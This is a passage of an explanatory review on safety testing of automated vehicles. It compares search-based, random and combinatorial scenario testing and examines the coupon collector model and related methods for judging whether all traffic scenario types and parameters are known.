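The table of reused tests gives a small additional check. If either borrowed test had produced a lower buffer than B's own test, B's search would have missed the worst case. Neither did, but there were only two. Repeated searches that kept ending at about the same value would be more convincing. Hauer and colleagues repeated their searches to rule out chance effects, but they don't report how much the results varied.

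### Search compared with other ways of choosing tests

The 2020 experiment does not compare search with random or systematic tests, so the best evidence on how search performs comes from other groups. In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) tested two prototypes of an emergency braking system in simulated scenes with up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians.

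The researchers compared a genetic algorithm with random testing and with *combinatorial testing*, which picks tests so that every combination of values for any two parameters occurs at least once. Covering every combination for two parameters took 978 tests, and for three it took 21,418. They ran the genetic algorithm and random testing ten times each, with roughly 1,000 tests per run. They also sorted the crashes into five types by what the car hit and, for a pedestrian, whether it struck the pedestrian's front or side.

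| Method | Crashes, system 1 | Crashes, system 2 | Crash types found (system 1 / system 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, average run | 198 | 397 | 5 / 4 in ten runs |
| Random, average run | 39 | 34 | 5 / 4 in ten runs |
| All pairs, 978 tests | 36 | 77 | 4 / 5 |
| All triples, 21,418 tests | 1,851 | 1,898 | 5 / 5 |

Search produced five times as many crashes as random testing on one system and almost twelve times as many on the other, but most of them were of the same few types. On the second system, ten searches totalling over 9,000 simulations never produced a frontal collision with the second pedestrian, although one of the 978 tests for pairs did. Klück and colleagues attribute a similar pattern on the first system to the search concentrating on crashes with the first pedestrian, which were easier to find. They call the result "unspecified" when a search finds no failure.

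Hauer and Pretschner's method would partly remedy this by searching each scenario type separately. The Graz search covered all kinds of scene at once and rewarded any low time to collision. A fitness function that required an encounter with the second pedestrian would keep the search away from the first, but an engineer would have to think of that situation beforehand.

The missing crash type also shows that a statistical bound from random tests holds only for the distribution from which the tester draws them. None of the 9,780 random tests of the second system produced this crash, which would suggest that it affects less than about 0.03% of the space. Yet 1.3% of the tests for triples ended in it, evidently because the random generator produced the relevant scenes much less often than the systematic method did.

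Search can also miss failures within a single scenario type. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) found this with an industrial valet-parking system in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* In their scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle into the path of the car. Because the scenario has only three parameters, they could simulate a full grid of 25 values for each, 15,625 tests in all, and so knew fairly well where the system fails. They then ran NSGA-II, a widely used multi-objective genetic algorithm, and random testing ten times each, with 2,000 simulations per run.

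Coverage was measured as the average distance from each failing point on the grid to the nearest failure that the method had found. Under the loosest of three definitions of failure, this distance was 0.23 for NSGA-II and 0.07 for random testing, so random testing covered the failures better. In one run, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random testing only 89, but NSGA-II's were bunched together. Under the strictest definition, by which only 0.4% of the grid failed, random testing still had the lower average distance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

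NSGA-II was better than random testing at finding a first failure. Under the strictest definition, it needed 3.4 rounds on average, compared with 10 for random testing. Sorokin and colleagues also tried a version of NSGA-II that favors tests unlike earlier ones. Its tests were more spread out, but they still didn't cover the failures better than random testing.

Sorokin and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. With two scores, the best compromises form a line, which can't cover the area that the failing tests fill. The 2020 experiment by Hauer and colleagues used a single score, for which the ideal result is usually one point. Sorokin's group didn't test single-score search, but their reasoning suggests that it would cover even less.

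Search tends to bunch its tests together, and how much this matters depends on the question. One failure is enough to show that a system is unsafe, and search finds it sooner. An engineer who wants to repair the system needs to know all the places where it fails, because fixing one cluster of failures may leave another untouched. If the search finds no failures, its speed suggests that an easy one would have turned up, but the bunching makes it doubtful that the search looked everywhere.

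In a newer study, multi-objective search clearly beat random search, but on a different task. *TESTNAV* (2026) combines disturbances of varying severity and searches for the best trade-offs between harming a system's performance and keeping its input close to the original. Where there were many such trade-offs, it scored 0.704 for recovering them, compared with 0.510 for random search. This is consistent with the valet-parking result, because multi-objective search is designed to find the best trade-offs, which are only a small part of all failures.

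### Could a search come with a guarantee?

Tests that reveal no failures provide a guarantee only when combined with assumptions about what happens between the tests. Hungar proposes this approach in *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, an abstract from the German Aerospace Center. Hungar makes assumptions about how the system works internally and how to express the safety of a traffic situation mathematically. From these, Hungar derives a criterion for when the tests are sufficient and a procedure for exploring the scenario space until they meet it.

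A simplified example shows how such assumptions can help. Suppose engineers knew that moving the other car's starting position by one metre never changes the smallest buffer by more than one metre. With the other parameters fixed, a test with a buffer of 20 metres would then rule out violations for all starting positions within 20 metres on either side, while a test with a buffer of 2.8 metres would rule them out only within 2.8 metres. The tester could therefore space tests further apart where the buffer is large.

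The assumption is hard to justify because driving software makes decisions. A slightly different starting position may cause the ego vehicle to move in ahead of the other car instead of behind it. The outcome then changes abruptly, and the calculation fails at that point. In 2021, Hungar was still developing, implementing and testing the idea.

Any such guarantee would also apply only to the simulated car. Hauer and colleagues left out sensing, so their planner always had the other car's exact position. They did model the ego vehicle's physics, and the result for C depends on that model. In a simulator that moves the car exactly as planned, B and C would behave identically and C's fault would disappear. Klück and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check their simulator against real driving, and their scenes leave out variations in the road.

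For B, an error of three metres in the simulated braking distance could turn the 2.8-metre buffer into a violation. Engineers can repeat that test on a track to check whether the buffer is real. But if the simulator wrongly shows a dangerous situation as harmless, the search gives them no reason to test it.

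## Whether all types of traffic situation are known

Each search covers one scenario type, so even a perfect search gives no information about a type missing from the engineer's list. In their 2019 paper on scenario types, Hauer and colleagues therefore split the *test ending criterion*, the rule for when enough testing has been done, into two questions: whether the engineers tested every scenario type, and whether they tested each type enough. The paper addresses only the first question.

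Engineers cannot establish by reasoning alone that they know all types of traffic situation, because someone can always invent another, such as a kangaroo on the road. Hauer and colleagues limit the question to types that occur in real traffic. They calculate how much recorded driving engineers need before a missing type would probably have appeared.

### The coupon collector model

The *coupon collector's problem* is to work out how many stickers a collector must buy before an album is probably full, when the stickers come in random order and some are rarer than others. In the 2019 paper, the scenario types are the stickers and each recorded traffic situation is a purchase.

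The engineers first sort their recordings into types and work out each type's share, $p_j$. These shares alone would only tell them how long it takes to see the types they already know. Hauer and colleagues therefore add an imaginary unseen type with an assumed probability $p_{\text{new}}$, and shrink the known shares to make room for it:

$$p'_j = (1 - p_{\text{new}})\, p_j$$

If $p_{\text{new}}$ is 0.001, a type that made up 2.5% of the recordings now counts as 2.4975%.

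A computer then draws random situations from this mix until it has drawn every type, including the imaginary one, and counts the draws. It repeats this many times. The required sample size is the number of draws within which 95% of the runs finish, or 99% for a stricter test. Engineers who have more recordings than that and have still found no new type can stop collecting.

Hauer and colleagues tried four mixes of scenario types. Only the city mix with six types uses real driving data, from the US Department of Transportation. They invented the other three. The table gives the number of recordings required for 95% and 99% confidence.

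| Mix | Rarest known type | Unseen type: 0.001 | Unseen type: 0.0001 | Unseen type: 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 15 types | 0.025 | 2,991 / 4,608 | 29,966 / 45,930 | 332,544 / 510,755 |
| Highway, 45 types | 0.003 | 3,001 / 4,594 | 30,312 / 46,561 | 333,595 / 512,982 |
| City, 6 types | 0.0019 | 3,063 / 4,634 | 29,988 / 45,881 | 299,330 / 460,993 |
| City, 30 types | 0.0001 | 46,007 / 62,250 | 47,876 / 63,862 | 299,600 / 458,658 |

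The number of recordings needed depends mainly on how rare the rarest type is, because the collector usually finds all the other types while waiting for it. The number of known types has little effect, as the two highway mixes show. The city mix with 30 types needs so many recordings, even when the unseen type is fairly common, because half of its known types have probabilities of only 0.0001 to 0.0005.

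In the paper's main example, engineers have 50,000 highway recordings and know 45 types of traffic situation. If an unseen type has a probability of 0.0001, they need 46,561 recordings at 99% confidence, so they have enough. If its probability is 0.00001, they need 512,982 and must keep collecting.

### Checking the numbers by hand

When the unseen type is by far the rarest, a short formula can replace the simulation. The chance that $n$ independent recordings all miss a type with probability $p$ is $(1-p)^n$. Engineers who want to see the type with confidence $\tau$ therefore need

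$$n = \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a probability of 0.001, this gives about 2,995 recordings at 95% confidence and 4,603 at 99%, close to the simulated values. For 0.00001, it gives about 299,600 and 460,500. The city mixes agree with this, but all four highway values are some 11% too high. Chance can't explain the difference, which is at least ten times the paper's reported standard deviation. The values would fit a probability of 0.000009, so the input may have been slightly wrong. The example should need about 460,500 recordings instead of 512,982, but even the lower number is far more than 50,000.

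The simulation also solves a harder problem than the engineers have, because it waits for every type to appear, including those they have already seen. By the formula, in the city mix with 30 types, an unseen type with a probability of 0.001 would turn up within about 2,995 recordings at 95% confidence. The other 43,000 recordings in the table are for meeting rare types already on the list.

This helps to explain why a 2025 paper appears to contradict the 2019 paper on whether the number of categories matters. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, by Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, applied the model to highD, a public set of drone recordings of German highways. A neural network sorted 9,841 scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories. For an unseen type with a probability of 0.001, the required number at 95% confidence rose with the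 number of categories, from 3,853 to 29,986 and then 35,773. Roßberg and colleagues concluded that the number of categories does matter.

A category with a single member among 9,841 scenes has a share of about 0.0001, so the formula gives roughly 29,500 recordings for it. The finer catalogues probably contain a few such categories, and the extra recordings only serve to find them again. For an unseen type with a probability of 0.00001, all three catalogues need about 300,000 recordings, as the formula predicts.

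Roßberg and colleagues have a better argument for their conclusion. Engineers will normally want to rule out types rarer than the ones they have found. A finer catalogue contains rarer types, so it lowers the threshold and increases the amount of data needed.

### What the 99% refers to

Hauer and colleagues write that, with 99% probability, no new scenario type has a probability of 0.0001 or more. Their calculation supports only the weaker claim that the recordings would very probably have contained such a type if it existed. The probability that none exists also depends on how likely such a type was before the recordings were examined. Suppose the engineers were 99% sure beforehand that exactly one such type was missing from their list. After 46,050 recordings without it, they should still think there is a 50% chance that it exists.

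The 99% also applies to only one type at a time. With 50,000 recordings, the chance of missing a particular type that has a probability of 0.0001 is 0.7%. If there are a hundred such types, the chance of missing at least one is about 50%.

Both figures assume that the recordings are independent, a condition of the model that Hauer and colleagues acknowledge. Real recordings come in batches from the same road on the same day. Suppose it snows on 1% of days, and 1% of the situations on those days are of a type that occurs only in snow. The overall probability of this type is then 0.0001. A team that records 500 situations on each of 100 randomly chosen days collects the 50,000 recordings but has a 37% chance of never recording in snow.

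The recordings must also come from the places where the system will drive. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal the scenario types found in the mountains. The later highway study by Roßberg and colleagues has a related weakness. They balanced their data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common. Lane changes therefore make up about two thirds of their scenes, and the shares in their catalogues do not match those in real traffic.

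Somebody also has to choose the threshold. The 2019 paper takes it as given and states that a suitable value is hard to choose in advance. If each traffic situation lasts ten seconds, even one with a probability of 0.0001 comes up about every 28 hours of driving, so many commuters would meet it several times a year. At 0.00001, it comes up about every 280 hours, which is still very common compared with fatal accidents.

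### Many rare types together

Lowering the threshold doesn't help much if the danger is spread over a huge number of very rare types of situation. Koopman illustrates this in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) with two imaginary worlds. In both, a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The developers see only 1% of them, and after fixing those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles. Statisticians call a distribution like the second *heavy-tailed*. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman suggests that engineers should generalize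 from what they observe to whole classes of unusual situations, but warns that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may not be enough.

The coupon collector model doesn't address this well as it stands, because it adds only one imaginary type. A small change would make it cover all the missing types at once. The engineers would finalize their list before collecting new recordings. If the unlisted types together make up a share $q$ of traffic, the chance that $n$ new recordings contain none of them is $(1-q)^n$, however many types there are. If about 46,050 new recordings contained no unlisted type, the engineers could conclude with 99% confidence that all unlisted types together make up at most 0.01% of situations. The 50,000 recordings in the paper's example can't be used for this, because the engineers took some of the 45 types from them.

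Even then, the amount of data needed grows quickly as the situations get rarer. To show at 95% confidence that unlisted situations arise less than once every million miles, engineers need about three million miles without encountering one. For events as rare as fatal accidents, they need the distances that made road testing infeasible. But unlike road testing, this data collection can use ordinary cars, and the count doesn't start again with every software update, because the list of traffic situations doesn't depend on the software version.

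In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman doesn't demand a complete list either. He argues that developers need to catch enough rare cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable, and that this is easily a decade away. He points out that a rare case may contain nothing unusual. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding up the pole, the car must stay put until the worker turns the sign around. In a catalogue with one type for "stop sign with a person beside it", both situations would count as known.

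### Letting the data define the types

Experts usually write the lists of scenario types, so the boundaries between types depend on how those experts think about traffic. In *Clustering Traffic Scenarios Using Mental Models as Little as Possible* (2020), Hauer, Gerostathopoulos, Pretschner and colleagues used an algorithm to group recorded traffic instead. They took two recordings from highD, one of a two-lane road and one of a three-lane road, each covering a 420-metre stretch. They treated each car's trip through the camera's view as one scenario, which gave them 346 and 414 scenarios respectively.

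For each car, they tracked the distances to up to eight neighbours within 60 metres, both along the road and across it, which gives 16 curves. They rescaled the curves to compare their shapes rather than their absolute values. Then they compared every pair of cars with *dynamic time warping*, which stretches and shifts curves in time so that a slow overtaking manoeuvre can match a quick one. They described each car by its differences from all the others and used *k-means*, a standard algorithm, to group cars with similar descriptions, so nobody had to define a lane change beforehand.

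The researchers still had to choose the number of clusters. A common quality score was best with two, but these mostly separated the cars by lane and were no use for testing. They instead chose the point beyond which more clusters brought little improvement, which gave 57 clusters for the two-lane road and 78 for the three-lane road. Inspecting these by hand, they found 38 and 67 distinct scenario types, because some common types filled several clusters. In one cluster, the car drives in the left lane with another behind it, passes a car on the right and moves over in front of it.

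Hauer and colleagues recommend clustering in addition to expert lists. An expert can think of a situation that no camera has recorded, but may overlook one that happens every day or lump together situations that a tester should separate. Clustering can't find situations missing from its data, and can't distinguish wet roads from dry ones if nobody recorded the weather. Because the two methods make different mistakes, each can expose gaps in the other. The researchers did not compare their clusters with an expert list, so it remains unknown whether clustering finds types that experts miss.

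The data were also limited to two straight stretches without ramps, so no car could join or leave the highway. The sample had only 346 cars, and a type that makes up 0.5% of traffic has an 18% chance of being absent from a sample of that size.

The 2020 paper leaves the harder problem of how finely to divide traffic to further research. Roßberg and colleagues found that using more categories made each one resemble its members more closely, but did not better predict whether a car would change lanes. They know of no reliable measure for the right number of categories.

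A list of traffic situations is easy to complete if its categories are coarse. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) checked ten scenario categories against the highD dataset and found that about a quarter of all moments belonged to none of them. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the coverage to 100%, but they point out that replacing the whole list with "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway" would do the same.

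Another approach is to define the types by features, such as whether there is oncoming traffic or a pedestrian. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), three independent yes-or-no features give $2^3 = 8$ possible types, and a set of test drives that contains only one of them has a coverage of one eighth. The engineer can then name the seven missing types, which isn't possible with the coupon collector model. However, somebody has to think of every feature that matters.

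### Missing parameters

If the list of types is short and the types are broad, most of the variety has to come from the parameters. Sorting recordings into types will not reveal that a parameter is missing, however many recordings there are. Pretschner's group turned to the parameters in *Data-Driven Assessment of Parameterized Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Kolb, Hauer and colleagues, 2022).

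The choice of parameters also affects regulation. UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without a human driving. Such a system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. To judge what is preventable, the regulation compares the system with models of a skilled human driver in three scenario types: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and exposes a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, note that the regulation gives no reason for its choice of parameters.

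They tested that choice on 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 braking manoeuvres from highD. They simulated each one twice with four driver models, once with the other cars moving as recorded and once with that movement reduced to a few parameters. They repeated this at ten following distances, because the recordings contained no near-collisions. Then they checked whether each driver model failed in the same cases both times.

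The regulation describes braking by the speed before, the speed after and the average deceleration. Many failures disappeared when braking was described this way. The driver model failed when the car ahead braked as it had in reality, but passed the simplified version. Three to five parameters derived from the recorded speed curves worked much better. For cut-ins, results improved when the other car could accelerate or brake, while treating the lane change as instantaneous mostly produced false alarms. The best parameters varied with the driver model and the definition of failure, so a set that suits one system may hide the faults of another.

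de Gelder and Op den Camp want the regulation to require a justification for the chosen parameters. The problem is wider than one regulation. Glasmacher, Sonntag and Eckstein, in *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing*, report that scenario databases often don't fully specify the type of parametrization either.

### Coverage in standards and rules

Regulators have adopted the idea that tests must cover the situations a system will meet. According to de Gelder and colleagues, the UN's proposed framework for approving automated vehicles requires test scenarios to adequately cover the *operational design domain*, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) commissioned the scenario concept in *Evidenzorientierte Ableitung von sicherheitsrelevanten Grundszenarien (Steuerungs-Typen) für die Fahrdomäne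 Bundesautobahn* (2022), which aims to describe the whole driving task on the country's motorways.

ISO (2025) has since published ISO 34505, an international standard on evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases. It applies to level 3 automation, in which the system drives but may ask a human to take over, and to higher levels. According to the scope statement on the website of BSI, the British standards body, it includes methods for judging a test case by how frequent, critical or complex its scenario is. It also deals with how well the tests cover the requirements, the operational domain and the test criteria.

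Coverage of this kind compares the tests with an existing description. The coupon collector model addresses the situations that nobody has described, so a manufacturer could use it to support a claim that the description is complete. De Gelder and colleagues see a further gap between the conditions a manufacturer designs for and those the car meets on the road, and they leave how to measure it to future research.
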